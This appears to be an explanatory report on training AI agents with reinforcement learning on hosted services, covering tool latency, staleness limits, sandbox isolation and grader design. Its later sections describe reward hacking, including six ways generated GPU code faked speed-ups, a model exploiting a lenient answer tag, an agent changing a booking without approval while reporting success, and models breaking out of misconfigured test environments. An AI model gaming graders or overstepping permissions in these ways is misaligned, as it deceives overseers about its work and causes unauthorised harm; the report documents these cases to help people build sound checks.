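A tool call can take anywhere from milliseconds for a database lookup to many minutes for a simulation. *Libra* found that models respond to failed calls by diagnosing and retrying, so an unreliable tool lengthens the rollout by more than the time of the failed call itself.

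Sandboxes usually start quickly, with occasional long delays. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that creates sandboxes for agent training inside Amazon. The median start took 4.1 seconds if the machine already had the task's software image and 17.4 seconds if it had to download the image. When environments timed out in Gao and colleagues' test, the average step took 513 seconds, and start-up made up 78% of the rollout time. Such failures occurred in about one in ten steps of their production runs. After they stored copies of the images close to the machines, more than 99.99% of start-ups took less than a minute.

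Grading a coding agent means running tests, often in a second sandbox. Yan and colleagues traced what the trainer was waiting for in several runs. Waiting for tests took 8–11% of the trainer's time with one test suite and 38% with two, while waiting for a sandbox at the start of a rollout took at most 0.9%. These runs sampled and trained at the same time, so the trainer could work on other rollouts during much of the start-up delay. A customer with a similar agent would gain more from faster tests than from faster sandbox start-up.

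### One slow call in a hundred

AWS's default batch has 128 tasks with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts. If each rollout makes eight tool calls, a training step makes 8,192 calls. In this example, a turn normally takes ten seconds, so a rollout normally takes 80 seconds, but one call in a hundred takes an extra minute.

A rollout then has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99^8) of at least one slow call. About 79 of the 1,024 rollouts lose a minute or more, and the average rollout takes 85 seconds instead of 80. But a synchronous trainer does not update the weights until the last rollout has finished. In 94% of steps, at least one rollout has two slow calls and takes 200 seconds. If all the rollouts run at once, the slow calls add 6% to the average rollout time but about 150% to the step time.

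Real delays can be more uneven than this. In *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout of a coding agent took more than four times as long as the median.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it compares the rollouts within a group, so one slow rollout delays the other seven. In the example, only 8% of rollouts contain a slow call, but 47% of groups do. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by training on one rollout per task, which requires a baseline that does not come from a group.

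Some training programs also wait after each turn until all the tools have responded before sending the next batch of prompts to the model. With 1,024 calls per turn, about ten will be slow, so nearly every turn takes 70 seconds and the rollouts take 560 seconds. Letting each rollout continue as soon as its own tool responds avoids this wait. In *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, this change alone shortened training from 10.2 to 8.3 hours on software tasks and from 13.4 to 8.4 hours on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

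### How many calls the customer's servers must handle

If all 1,024 rollouts run at once and each calls a tool every ten seconds, the customer's servers receive about 100 calls a second. SageMaker runs at most 96 rollouts at a time, which reduces the load to about 10 calls a second. This limit also makes the step longer, since 1,024 rollouts of 85 seconds take about 15 minutes to pass through 96 slots. Slow calls delay the step less under this limit, because a new rollout starts whenever a slot becomes free. They add about 50 seconds to the 15 minutes, plus a short wait at the end of a synchronous step.

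On Tinker, the user's program decides how many rollouts run at once. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* recommends submitting all of a batch's sampling requests together, so the tools may well receive the full 100 calls a second unless the program limits its tool calls.

Average request rates can also be misleading, because rollouts tend to start and finish together. In one of Amazon's training campaigns, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 a second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Yan and colleagues had first used AWS's hosted Code Interpreter, which by default allowed 30 calls a second and 1,000 simultaneous sessions. The example's 1,024 rollouts would exceed both limits. AWS raised the limits for starting and using sessions, but when many short rollouts then ended together, requests to stop sessions reached about 117 a second, including retries, and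 rollouts timed out.

Amazon's replacement spreads out the creation of sandboxes. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, half the sandboxes were ready within 116 seconds and all of them within 308. A customer's tool server could handle bursts similarly by queuing requests. It should also space out retries, because immediately resending every failed request to an overloaded server will put it further behind.

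### Sampling and training at the same time

In asynchronous training, some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights. The trainer uses completed groups, while slow rollouts keep running and join a later batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compared 16 open-source training libraries and found that they had converged on using separate machines for the two jobs, with a buffer of finished rollouts in between.

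Part of the gain comes from overlapping the two phases, so that a step takes only as long as the slower one. If the weight update in the 366-second step overlapped completely with the other phase, the step would take about 282 seconds, making it 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from not waiting for the last rollout. In the slow-call example, machines that always have 1,024 rollouts in progress finish 1,024 every 85 seconds, compared with every 200 seconds when each batch waits for its slowest rollout.

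The published speed-ups are similar in size. Researchers have also tried starting more rollouts than a training step needs and stopping the slowest ones. *AgentMath* (2025) instead splits long rollouts into segments and runs one segment per step.

| Change | Measured in | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the next batch during the update | Gao and colleagues | 1.52× |
| Full RollArt system, compared with synchronous training | Gao and colleagues | 2.05× |
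| Let each rollout run at its own pace | *Part II* | 1.23× (software), 1.58× (ALFWorld) |
| Let each rollout run at its own pace, with simulated tool delays | Gao and colleagues | 1.23× to 2.27× |
| Start extra rollouts and stop the slowest | Gao and colleagues | Up to 1.62× |
| Split long rollouts into segments | *AgentMath* | 2.2× to 2.5× |

These figures cannot be multiplied together, because several of the changes remove the same waiting time. The 2.05× figure also includes the gain from matching tasks to different types of GPU. Gao and colleagues themselves built the systems they used for comparison.

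Asynchronous training cannot help when rollouts as a whole are too slow. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues' trainer still spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough rollouts.

Hosted services that train adapters can copy new weights to the sampling machines in almost no time after each update, because an adapter is only about 50 megabytes at rank 32, according to Hugging Face. In Gao and colleagues' system, sending the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model took up to 157 seconds before they overlapped the transfer with sampling.

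### Why old rollouts can destabilise training

A rollout that starts under version 40 of the weights and reaches the trainer at version 43 has a staleness of three updates. The trainer corrects for this with the token-by-token ratio described earlier, called the importance ratio:

ρ = (token's probability under the current weights) / (its probability under the weights that sampled it)

With the clipping described in Thinking Machines' *PPO*, the update tries to increase

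min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. For a fresh rollout, ρ starts at about 1 and the clip has no effect.

Stale rollouts may contribute nothing to training. For example, a token from the successful refund has an advantage of +1.73. If later updates have already made it 30% more likely, ρ is 1.3 and the clip fixes the expression at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. A small change in the weights no longer affects that value, so the token has no influence on the update. AWS warns customers about this loss of signal.

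Stale tokens from failed attempts can also do damage, because a few that have since become much more likely can dominate a batch. Suppose such a token has an advantage of −0.58 and is now three times as likely as when the model wrote it. The objective takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values, which here is the unclipped −1.74, so the update pushes the token's probability down three times as hard as it would for a fresh token.

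The ratio also corrects only for the token, not for the text before it. An older model may have reached situations that the current one never would. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the rollout, but the product quickly becomes extreme. The 20-turn agent in the earlier cost example writes 10,000 tokens, and if each became just 0.1% more likely, the whole rollout would become about 22,000 times as likely. Trainers therefore usually correct each token separately and limit staleness to keep the remaining error small.

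How much staleness a run tolerates depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and sent new weights to the sampler once every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling S roughly halved it. This makes sense because the error from stale weights depends on how far the weights have moved, which is roughly the number of updates times their size. Their analysis suggests that collapse happens when this error points in the same direction as the weights' recent movement, so that each update reinforces the drift.

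A lower learning rate can also postpone a collapse without preventing it. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the reward fell. A stable 50-step trial is therefore weak evidence that a run of several hundred steps will stay stable. Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without extra corrections for staleness, so other methods may tolerate more staleness.

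For agents, a small limit seems to give most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues tried limits from one to six updates, and raising the limit above one made steps at most 1.22 times faster. With a limit of two, the model improved faster at first but took slightly longer to reach high scores. They kept the limit at one.

### Time limits and staleness settings on each service

| | SageMaker | Tinker |
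|---|---|---|
| Staleness limit | 3 updates by default, from 0 to 10 | User chooses; Thinking Machines suggests starting below 5 |
| Rollouts in progress | 96 by default, from 32 to 96 | User's program decides |
| Time limit per rollout | 10 minutes by default, from 5 minutes to 24 hours | User's program decides |
| Retries | 3 per rollout by default, up to 10 | Tinker's library retries failed requests; the user's program handles failed rollouts |

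On SageMaker, a staleness limit of 0 makes training synchronous. AWS recommends this for investigating a collapse, and suggests a limit of 1 for fast environments. If more than about 1% of rollouts still fail after all their retries, AWS advises looking for the fault in the environment instead of adding retries.

The batch size determines whether the time limit or the staleness limit matters. With the example's default batch of 128 tasks, SageMaker needs about 15 minutes to collect enough rollouts for an update, so at most one update happens during a rollout that finishes within ten minutes. With 32 tasks, updates come about every four minutes, and two or three can happen during the same rollout. If a customer then raises the time limit to an hour, most of the extra time is useless because the staleness limit discards the longest rollouts anyway.

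Agents that SageMaker reaches through a Lambda forwarder are also limited by the forwarder's timeout. AWS's example sets it to 600 seconds, and Lambda has long capped a single run at 900. For longer rollouts, the agent must acknowledge the request and work in the background, as described earlier. If the forwarder times out while the agent is still working, SageMaker may retry the rollout, adding load to a tool that is already slow.

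Agents on AgentCore can also train through Tinker, using the rllm library. The settings in AWS's *rllm backend setup* allow 25 requests a second and five minutes per session. At 25 requests a second, 1,024 rollouts take 41 seconds to start, which is tolerable, but many agents will need sessions longer than five minutes.

Tinker's cookbook includes an asynchronous mode, which Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* described in December 2025 as experimental and off by default. This mode discards rollouts that exceed the staleness limit. The cookbook also logs how far the current model has drifted from the one that sampled the data, using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Thinking Machines has found that training is stable when this KL divergence is below 0.01.

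A safer option, called streaming, computes gradients for finished groups while other rollouts are still running but does not update the weights until the batch is complete. This shortens each step without making any rollout stale. Fireworks AI also starts training on finished groups early. Its example configuration uses 64 rollouts per step, keeps up to 128 in progress and allows a lag of two versions. Prime Intellect's *Async* gives a default lag of two versions for the company's trainer.

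Tinker adds its own delay because it trains adapters for several users on one pool of machines, in fixed cycles. Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures* gave the cycle length as about ten seconds in December 2025. A program that waits for the gradients before requesting the weight update takes three cycles per step, while one that sends both requests together takes one. Saving those 20 seconds hardly matters when rollouts take 15 minutes, but it could double the speed of a run whose rollouts take ten seconds.

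Thinking Machines advises users not to set their own time limits on requests to Tinker. When the service is busy, every request in a batch might exceed the limit, and the program would keep canceling and resubmitting them without making progress. This advice doesn't apply to tool calls, which run outside Tinker, so only the user's program can stop one that hangs.

OpenAI handled the scheduling for Agent RFT customers, and its published training settings did not include a staleness limit.

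### Which rollouts get dropped

Time limits and staleness limits both discard the longest rollouts first. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the model updates that happen while a rollout is still running from those that happen while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. More updates happen during longer rollouts. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes one test with fixed delays and another in which longer responses are staler.

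If updates come every four minutes and the limit is three updates, no rollout longer than about 16 minutes can reach the trainer. A support agent whose warehouse queries take 20 minutes would never learn from tickets that need such a query, however many the dataset contains. The training reward might still look good, since it may average only the rollouts that reached the trainer.

Tasks that only sometimes run long also lose rollouts. Failed tool calls tend to lengthen a rollout, so the discarded rollouts will include many in which the agent made a mistake and recovered. Learning from such recoveries is one of the main reasons to train on the agent's own rollouts.

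Starting extra rollouts and keeping the first to finish has a similar effect. For example, a trainer might start ten attempts at one ticket and keep the first eight to finish. If four attempts are slow and careful and all succeed, while six are quick and two of those succeed by luck, the trainer keeps all six quick attempts but only two careful ones. Lucky guesses then make up half of the successes instead of a third, so the update gives them more of the credit.

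Giving slow rollouts a reward of 0 is usually worse than dropping them, because it penalises careful work, just as marking a cut-off output wrong does.

Keeping unfinished rollouts and continuing them after the update is better, as *AgentMath* does with its segments. RollArt pauses the rollouts, loads the new weights and continues from the same text. Each token keeps the probability recorded when the model wrote it, so the importance ratios remain valid even though several versions of the model wrote the rollout. As of December 2025, Tinker could not change the weights in the middle of a rollout.

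Customers who cannot continue old rollouts should at least record which ones they lose. If warehouse tickets make up 20% of the dataset but only 2% of the rollouts that reach the trainer, the limits are too tight. Larger batches reduce staleness because they leave more time between updates.

### Who pays for the wait

Training services that bill per token, such as SageMaker and Tinker, do not charge for the time a tool takes. Tinker can do this because its machines work on other users' adapters while the tool runs. The customer still pays for the sandboxes and tool servers, and probably for the tokens in any rollout that the trainer discards. Long waits might also raise the token bill if the service clears the prompt from its cache before the tool responds.

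Customers who rent GPUs by the hour pay directly for idle time. A ten-minute stall costs about $160 at the roughly $980 an hour estimated earlier for AWS's self-managed HyperPod set-up. Reserved GPUs cost the same whether busy or idle, so a stall does not raise the bill, but it uses up time that another training run could have had. GPUs reserved for judge models can also sit idle. Gao and colleagues set aside four GPUs for one and used only 7.4% of their capacity on average.

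The billing method also determines whether it pays to speed up the tools. At Amazon, sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, so spending more on them could be worthwhile if it kept the GPUs busy. Yan and colleagues tried keeping grading sandboxes ready in advance, which reduced the median wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. Doing so also multiplied the reserved processor time by 2.5, which at Amazon's prices would add roughly 2.5–6% of the GPU cost. After the first step, training was not clearly faster in the three pairs of runs. A per-token customer has even less reason to pay for idle sandboxes, since any GPU time saved would be the service's.

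## What must the customer's environment and grader get right?

A slow tool delays training, but a tool that returns the wrong record or a grader that rewards the wrong attempt can make the agent worse, because the training algorithm treats every reward as correct. On all three services, the result therefore depends heavily on software that the customer writes.

### Why not train on the live system?

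AWS advises against training the agent on the company's real order database and refund tool. That environment is the easiest to build because it already exists, but training works by trial and error, and the agent's mistakes would have real effects. Of the four attempts at the double-charge ticket, one refunded both charges and another refunded the wrong order. Even correct refunds become a problem when the agent attempts every ticket eight times. A 50-step run with SageMaker's default settings has 51,200 rollouts, and if half of them issued a $60 refund, the run would pay out about $1.5 million.

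Live data also changes during training. If an employee refunds order 4417 on Tuesday, the agent should leave it alone on Wednesday, but the grader still scores a refund as correct. The same behaviour then gets a different score, and the customer can't tell whether the model or the data has changed. The 100 calls a second in the earlier example would also compete with requests from real customers.

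### Three substitutes for live tools

AWS recommends a simulation that keeps the production tools' formats and business rules but runs on recorded or isolated data. How to build it depends on what each tool does.

A tool that only reads data can replay recorded responses. The customer-service task in SOP-Bench has ten such tools, including one that validates an account. Each looks up its arguments in a fixed file and returns the matching row, so the same call always gets the same answer. This works when the customer can list the possible inputs in advance, but it works badly for a search tool, because most of the queries an agent could write will have no recording. It is better to run a real search over a frozen copy of the documents, as OpenAI did with its 2,800 financial reports.

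If a tool changes data, each rollout needs its own small database. When the agent refunds $60 and then looks up the order again, the order should show the refund. The environment creates the database from a fixed starting state at the beginning of each rollout and deletes it at the end.

When the agent produces code, SQL or a calculation, the environment can run it. AWS suggests a container for code and a temporary in-memory database for each rollout that uses SQL. The results are then real, but the agent's mistakes affect only the container or temporary database.

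### What a simulation leaves out

An agent adapts to the simulation it trains in, including the simulation's errors. If the simulated refund tool accepts any amount but the real one requires a manager's approval above $50, the agent will learn to send requests that the real tool rejects. If the simulated lookup never times out, the agent won't practice handling timeouts. VideoToBlog's *Build Hour*, a summary of an OpenAI training session, recommends giving the training tools the same failures and rate limits as the production ones.

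Simulated customers are also simpler than real ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a business-agent environment built largely at Microsoft. A language model plays the customer, who cooperates, has one fixed goal, and reveals further facts when the agent asks. Such a customer can teach an agent to ask for missing information, but not to deal with someone who changes their mind halfway through.

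The choice of tasks matters as much as the tools. Mako, the company that trained GPT-5 to write GPU code, tested this by comparing training sets on 166 problems from the KernelBench benchmark. It published the results under the name Makora in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026).

| Training problems | Correct on the test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
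| 100 chosen at random from the company's own collection | 41.0% |
| 100 others from KernelBench | 56.6% |
| 1,000 from the company's own collection | 58.4% |

A hundred problems from the right source did almost as well as a thousand from another. Some of that advantage may come from learning the benchmark's style, but a support desk would also want its agent to learn the style of its own tickets.

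Before training, a customer can measure part of the gap between the simulated tools and the production ones by replaying past production calls through the simulated tools and counting how often the responses differ.

### Isolation, resets and repeatable scores

Each rollout needs its own copy of the data, so Cognition gave each one a separate machine. Li and colleagues specify that two attempts at a task must not share database rows, cached tool results or side effects. The cache is easy to forget. Suppose every attempt has a fresh order database, but the lookup tool stores recent answers in a shared cache. If one attempt refunds order 4417 and looks it up again, the next attempt may read the cached record and conclude that there is nothing left to refund.

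The environment also has to clean up after every rollout. AWS advises recording everything the agent creates and deleting it whether the agent answers, runs out of turns or crashes. If the clean-up code runs only after a normal finish, a refund the agent issued before a crash can remain in the data. The service then retries the rollout on the same data, the agent issues the refund again, and the grader finds two refunds.

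Finally, identical behaviour should get an identical score. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code, as a source of noise in the reward. GRPO can amplify this noise. If all eight attempts at a task are correct and pass, the group has no effect on training. But if a flaky test fails one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, so the update pushes strongly against a correct solution. A test that fails at random 1% of the time would do this to about 8% of such groups.

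A crashed machine has the same effect if the service scores the rollout as 0. According to VideoToBlog, this happened in Cognition's training, and the company invested in monitoring to catch such failures. Microsoft's preview avoided the problem by discarding rollouts whose tools kept failing.

Rewards based on speed are harder to reproduce because the same program takes a slightly different time on each run. Tehrani and colleagues timed each program 100 times and used the median. They also left out problems that took less than a millisecond, where measurement noise would hide any improvement. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* warns that leftover compiled files can give one program an unfair advantage, and recommends timing the fastest programs again.

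### Securing the tools and containing the agent

Agent RFT called tools over the public internet, so anyone who found the address of a refund tool could try to call it. VideoToBlog recommends putting each tool behind authentication and making sure it can handle the load. The access key should work only for the training copy of the data, so a leaked key exposes no real orders. SageMaker and Tinker customers can avoid public tool addresses.

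Authentication blocks outsiders, but it doesn't protect the lookup tool from the model, which has a valid key and will try unusual inputs. The tool should therefore check an order number from the model as carefully as one typed into a public website.

Agents that run code need stronger containment. AI Engineer (2026) distinguishes security isolation, which keeps a program away from data and systems it should not reach, from resource isolation, which stops it from using up the machine's memory or processor. Ordinary Linux containers can limit resource use, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel could escape the container.

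Amazon published a sample grader that runs a model's code against tests and limits that code to 30 seconds of processor time, 2 GB of memory and 64 processes. It also clears the environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Neither measure blocks network connections, so the customer has to block them separately. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises, after a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

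The grader also needs protection from the agent. Amazon's sample prints the test results next to a random marker so that the generated code cannot print a fake result. Amazon also recommends checking that the expected number of tests ran, in case the model adds easy ones. But the sample puts the generated code, the tests and the marker in the same file, so the code could open it and read the marker. It would be safer to keep the tests and the marker in a separate process that the generated code cannot inspect.

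### Grading what the agent changed

The grader for the double-charge ticket checks only refunds against order 4417, so an agent that issues the correct refund and also refunds order 4418 would still get full marks.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) compares the records before and after each rollout and rejects the rollout if any changes are wrong, missing or extra. It does not prescribe a sequence of tool calls, so an agent can look things up in any order. In one test, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller everything was done. A grader that read only the final message could easily have scored those attempts as successes.

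Microsoft's researchers then trained the model, using the same kind of check as the reward. After 50 steps on tasks from outside the benchmark, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. This one example shows that a grader can teach an agent when not to act, though not how well the method works in general. A support agent's dataset needs tickets where the right outcome is no refund, because an agent trained only on valid complaints could earn full reward by refunding every customer.

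### A reward that rose while the benchmark score fell

A post on the AWS Machine Learning Blog describes a faulty reward in detail. AWS engineers were training GPT-OSS-20B on SOP-Bench, whose tasks cover 12 business domains. They first trained on all the tasks together, but the tasks competed and the reward fluctuated. They then restricted training to aircraft inspection, where the agent follows a procedure and reports its findings in several fields.

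The training reward now levelled off at about 3.7 out of 5, while the reward on validation tasks fell. On the benchmark itself, the model did worse than it had before training.

The engineers read the trajectories and found two faults in the prompt's worked example. The example left out a field that the answer key required, so the model could not give a complete answer. It also wrapped the answer in the wrong tag for the benchmark.

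The grader made the second fault worse. The benchmark reads only answers inside a `final_output` tag, but in one run the reward function also accepted a `final_response` tag. The model learned to leave out the tag that the benchmark needed, so its reward rose while its benchmark score fell. The model was probably following the faulty example, and the grader didn't correct this because it gave credit for either tag.

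The engineers corrected the example and dropped the field that the model could not answer. AWS reports that after training, task success on the benchmark rose by 13 percent and accuracy on individual fields by about 16 percent.

These gains are hard to interpret because AWS does not give the starting scores. A 13 percent rise from a score of 50% could mean 63% or 56.5%. AWS also does not say whether the original model got the corrected prompt in the comparison. If it did not, some of the improvement came from fixing the example and would have appeared without training. The account is better evidence of the fault than of the gains, because the model's reward rose while its benchmark score fell on the same answers.

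### GPU code that only looked new

In Mako's case, the model found ways to earn reward without doing the task. Mako gave GPT-5 a working program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asked it to write a GPU kernel (a small program that carries out an operation on a graphics processor) that produced the same result faster. The grader ran both, compared their outputs and measured the speed.

The model could pass the comparison by using the original program. Hang and Zhou said that Mako found seven kinds of cheating when it read early rollouts. Tehrani and colleagues list six:

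| Name | What the generated code did |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Called the original PyTorch operation |
| Identity kernel | Called the original operation, then used a new kernel to copy the result |
| No-op kernel | Used new kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Ran a new kernel and ignored its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Put the new kernel in a branch that never ran |
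| Forgotten kernel | Defined a new kernel but never called it |

The reward formula shows why cheating paid. Incorrect code gets 0. Correct code gets

σ(1 + s − 1.8)

where s is its speed relative to PyTorch's own compiler and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Code as fast as the compiler's gets 0.55, and code twice as fast gets 0.77. Before training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels 43.7% of the time, at an average of 0.73 times the compiler's speed, so an honest attempt would earn about 0.21 on average. Calling the original operation would earn up to 0.55 every time if it ran as fast as the compiled version.

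Mako added two checks, and code that fails either one gets no reward. The first analyses the program without running it. It starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code refers to, and requires at least one new kernel among them. This catches a forgotten kernel, but a ghost optimisation could pass because its kernel's name still appears in the code. The second check is a GPT-5 judge that looks for known kinds of cheating and can also flag new ones. Since the judge and the model in training were both GPT-5, they may have shared some weaknesses.

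For this kind of work, Databricks adds tests that the model never sees and automatically flags speed-ups that the hardware could not physically achieve, such as a hundredfold gain. The problem extends beyond Mako. *Dr. Kernel*, a separate study of training models to write kernels, also warns of reward hacking and of models that produce only trivially correct code.

With the checks in place, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0% on 264 problems, with one attempt at each. Speed improved less, with the share of problems on which the model beat the compiler rising from 14.8% to 21.8%. On average, its correct kernels still ran at only 0.81 times the speed of the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which favoured correctness over speed.

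OpenAI's engineers said that Mako beat the state of the art by 72% when it took the best of three attempts, but they did not name the competitor or the measure. The paper reports a similar number, 72.9%, but that is the share of problems on which Mako's full multi-agent system beat the compiler. The model did not use tools during the training that the paper describes, so the case is stronger evidence about graders than about learning to use tools.

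### Partial credit or all-or-nothing?

Cosine, which builds coding agents for large companies, at first gave its agent partial credit for trying. The model improved its style and tone instead of its code. Cosine then changed the grader so that an attempt got no reward unless the final code passed its tests.

The strict rule made rewards rare. If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, a batch of 64 rollouts has a 27% chance of containing no successes, in which case the model learns nothing from that step. With 256 rollouts, the chance falls to 0.6%. Cosine therefore used larger batches and more computing power. Once code passed the tests, a judge model marked it down for wordiness, emojis and an unprofessional tone. The grader also gave extra reward to agents that had run tests and checked the output before declaring success.

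Zi and Hang report that the trained agent outperformed leading models on several coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench. They give no scores and do not compare the two graders on equal terms, so it is unclear how much the strict rule contributed.

Amazon trained its Nova Lite 2.0 model to ask questions before writing code, using 500 programming tasks with vague instructions. A simulated user knew the missing details and revealed them only when asked. At first, the model got a bonus for asking only if its final code also passed the tests, and it got a further reward for keeping the conversation short. Almost no code passed, so the model rarely got the bonus. It learned to guess immediately every time, because that was the quickest way to finish. All the attempts then looked alike, and training stopped making progress.

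Amazon changed the reward to a sum of separate parts. Passing every test was worth 1, asking on the first turn and later submitting code was worth 0.6, and guessing without asking cost 0.4. There was also a small penalty for repetition. Without that penalty, the possible scores are:

| | Code fails every test | Code passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Guesses immediately | −0.4 | 0.6 |

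The share of rollouts with a clarifying question rose from about 34% to 96%, but the code barely improved. Amazon found that the correctness score had been the same on every rollout, which usually means the grader never properly ran the code. The model had therefore learned only from the parts of the reward that still worked. The problem didn't show in the overall reward because the model was scoring higher for asking questions.

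This discovery also weakens Amazon's case against the original rule. Amazon blamed the collapse on hard tasks that made the bonus unreachable, but if the correctness score was already broken in that run, the bonus would have been unreachable even on easy tasks.

Hang and Zhou recommended rewards that vary continuously, so that a model can improve in small steps. But Cosine's experience suggests that partial credit should measure progress towards the result rather than style or effort. AWS's separate scores for each inspection field meet this standard better, but an agent can still exploit them. Suppose the correct answer for each of six fields is "success" in 80% of cases, independently. An agent that always answers "success" without inspecting anything would average 0.8 with partial credit. If all six fields had to be correct, it would succeed only 26% of the time.

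The choice between a strict reward and partial credit depends mainly on how often the untrained model succeeds. If it passes fairly often, a strict reward is safer. ThinkingBox's all-or-nothing check suited a model that already passed about half of the benchmark's attempts. If the model rarely passes, the customer can use larger batches, start with easier tasks, or give credit for parts of the final result. Mako's formula combines the two approaches by giving no reward for incorrect code and a graded reward for correct code.

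### Checks before and during training

The customer can easily find some of these faults before training starts by running a few scripted agents through the environment. An agent that issues the correct refund should get full reward. An agent that does nothing should get 0, and so should one that says it has issued a refund when it hasn't. A script that submitted correct code would probably have exposed Amazon's broken correctness score in minutes. Running the same script twice also tests whether resets work.

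Scripts cover only the mistakes the customer has thought of, so AWS also recommends trying the reward on real outputs from the untrained model. The customer scores the same outputs with a second, stricter grader and reads the ones where the two graders disagree. In the SOP-Bench case, an answer with the wrong tag would have earned a reward from the first grader and 0 from the stricter one.

Amazon advises tracking each part of the reward separately during training, especially how much it varies within groups. An average of 0 for correctness might only mean that the tasks are hard, but if the score never varies within any group, the model is learning nothing from it. Amazon also suggests sorting transcripts by the suspect part of the reward, since a broken part can be hard to spot when they are sorted by total reward and the other parts work.

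AWS tells customers to suspect reward hacking when the training reward rises but the validation reward stays flat. Overfitting to the training tasks can produce the same pattern. The check may also fail to detect real hacking, because validation presumably uses the same reward function. If the grader accepts the wrong tag on training tasks, it will accept it on validation tasks too, and both rewards will rise.

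### An evaluation that does not use the reward

The most important check is therefore a separate evaluation, with tasks kept out of training and a grader that shares no code with the reward. For the refund agent, the grader could strictly compare the whole order database before and after each attempt. AWS recommends building the evaluation before the reward and using it to score both the untrained model and a leading model, which shows how much room there is to improve. If the untrained model scores 0, AWS advises simplifying the task before training.

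By default, SageMaker's evaluation jobs run the agent on new tasks but score it with the agent's own reward function, so a grader that is lenient in training is equally lenient in evaluation. AWS's solution is to run a second evaluation job with a copy of the agent that reports a strict score as its reward.

The default settings also test each task only once, at a temperature of 0, according to AWS's *Model evaluation*, which gives little evidence of whether an agent is dependable. Li and colleagues' training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate on ThinkingBox's benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%. Kundu and Milletari report a much larger change in consistency, with the model passing all 20 attempts on 107 of 507 tasks, up from 38. SageMaker can report this as pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, but the customer must request at least k attempts per task and raise the temperature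 above 0.

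## How much have trained agents improved?

Few of the published gains from hosted training come with a separate evaluation of this kind. Most figures come from companies that sell the training or from their customers, often without the starting score or the size of the test. OpenAI's engineers gave the two fullest accounts, which cover the coding companies Cognition and Qodo.

### Choosing files and finding facts

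Cognition used Agent RFT for Devin's planning phase, in which the agent decides which files in a code repository to edit. According to Hang and Zhou, the training data paired users' requests with the files those users changed. The agent used shell commands to search and read files, then listed the ones it would edit. Each rollout's virtual machine held the code, ran the commands and graded the answer.

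The reward was the F1 score of the list, which falls if the agent misses a file or adds an unnecessary one:

F1 = 2 × correct files / (files the agent chose + files the user changed)

Suppose fixing a billing bug required changing four files. An agent that lists three of them and three irrelevant files scores 0.6. An agent that lists all 40 files in the folder includes all four but scores only 0.18.

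Training on about 100 examples raised the score by 5 points, and training on 1,000 raised it by 10. Hang and Zhou did not name the measure, but it was probably F1. Planning also took four steps instead of eight to ten, because the agent learned to send many searches at once in its first step. Devin could therefore start editing sooner, though it may have run as many searches as before. These results don't show whether the finished code improved, because the reward covered only the choice of files.

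Qodo trained GPT-5 to answer developers' questions about large codebases, using about 1,000 real questions and answers from eight repositories. The reward was recall, the share of the relevant facts that the agent retrieved. Training raised recall from 0.68 to 0.74. The trained agent also took 10–15% fewer tool-call steps and wrote half as many tokens to its tools. Before training, GPT-5 sometimes made more than 15 calls for one question, but after training its runs clustered around two to four.

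Recall does not penalise irrelevant material, so an agent can raise it by retrieving more. That is less likely to explain the gain here, because tool use fell. A fairly large test is also needed to distinguish a gain of 0.06 from chance. If recall has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions and the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04 with 100 test questions and 0.013 with 1,000.

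### When supervised training did better

TensorZero, a company whose software runs both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, got mixed results from OpenAI's earlier service. Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* compared o4-mini trained with reinforcement fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini trained on good examples.

The first task was to extract names from text. Reinforcement fine-tuning on ten examples improved o4-mini and cost $65, while supervised training on the same ten cost 9 cents. Supervised training on all 127 available examples gave the best results and cost 41 cents.

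In the second task, the agent worked in a Linux terminal. Reinforcement fine-tuning on two conversations cost $169 and improved the model significantly, whereas the model given supervised training got worse.

In the third task, which resembled the refund example, a retail agent looked up orders and then cancelled, changed or returned them according to a policy. Reinforcement fine-tuning on two conversations cost $202 and worsened the agent's performance, while supervised training on the same two conversations cost $1.80 and improved performance.

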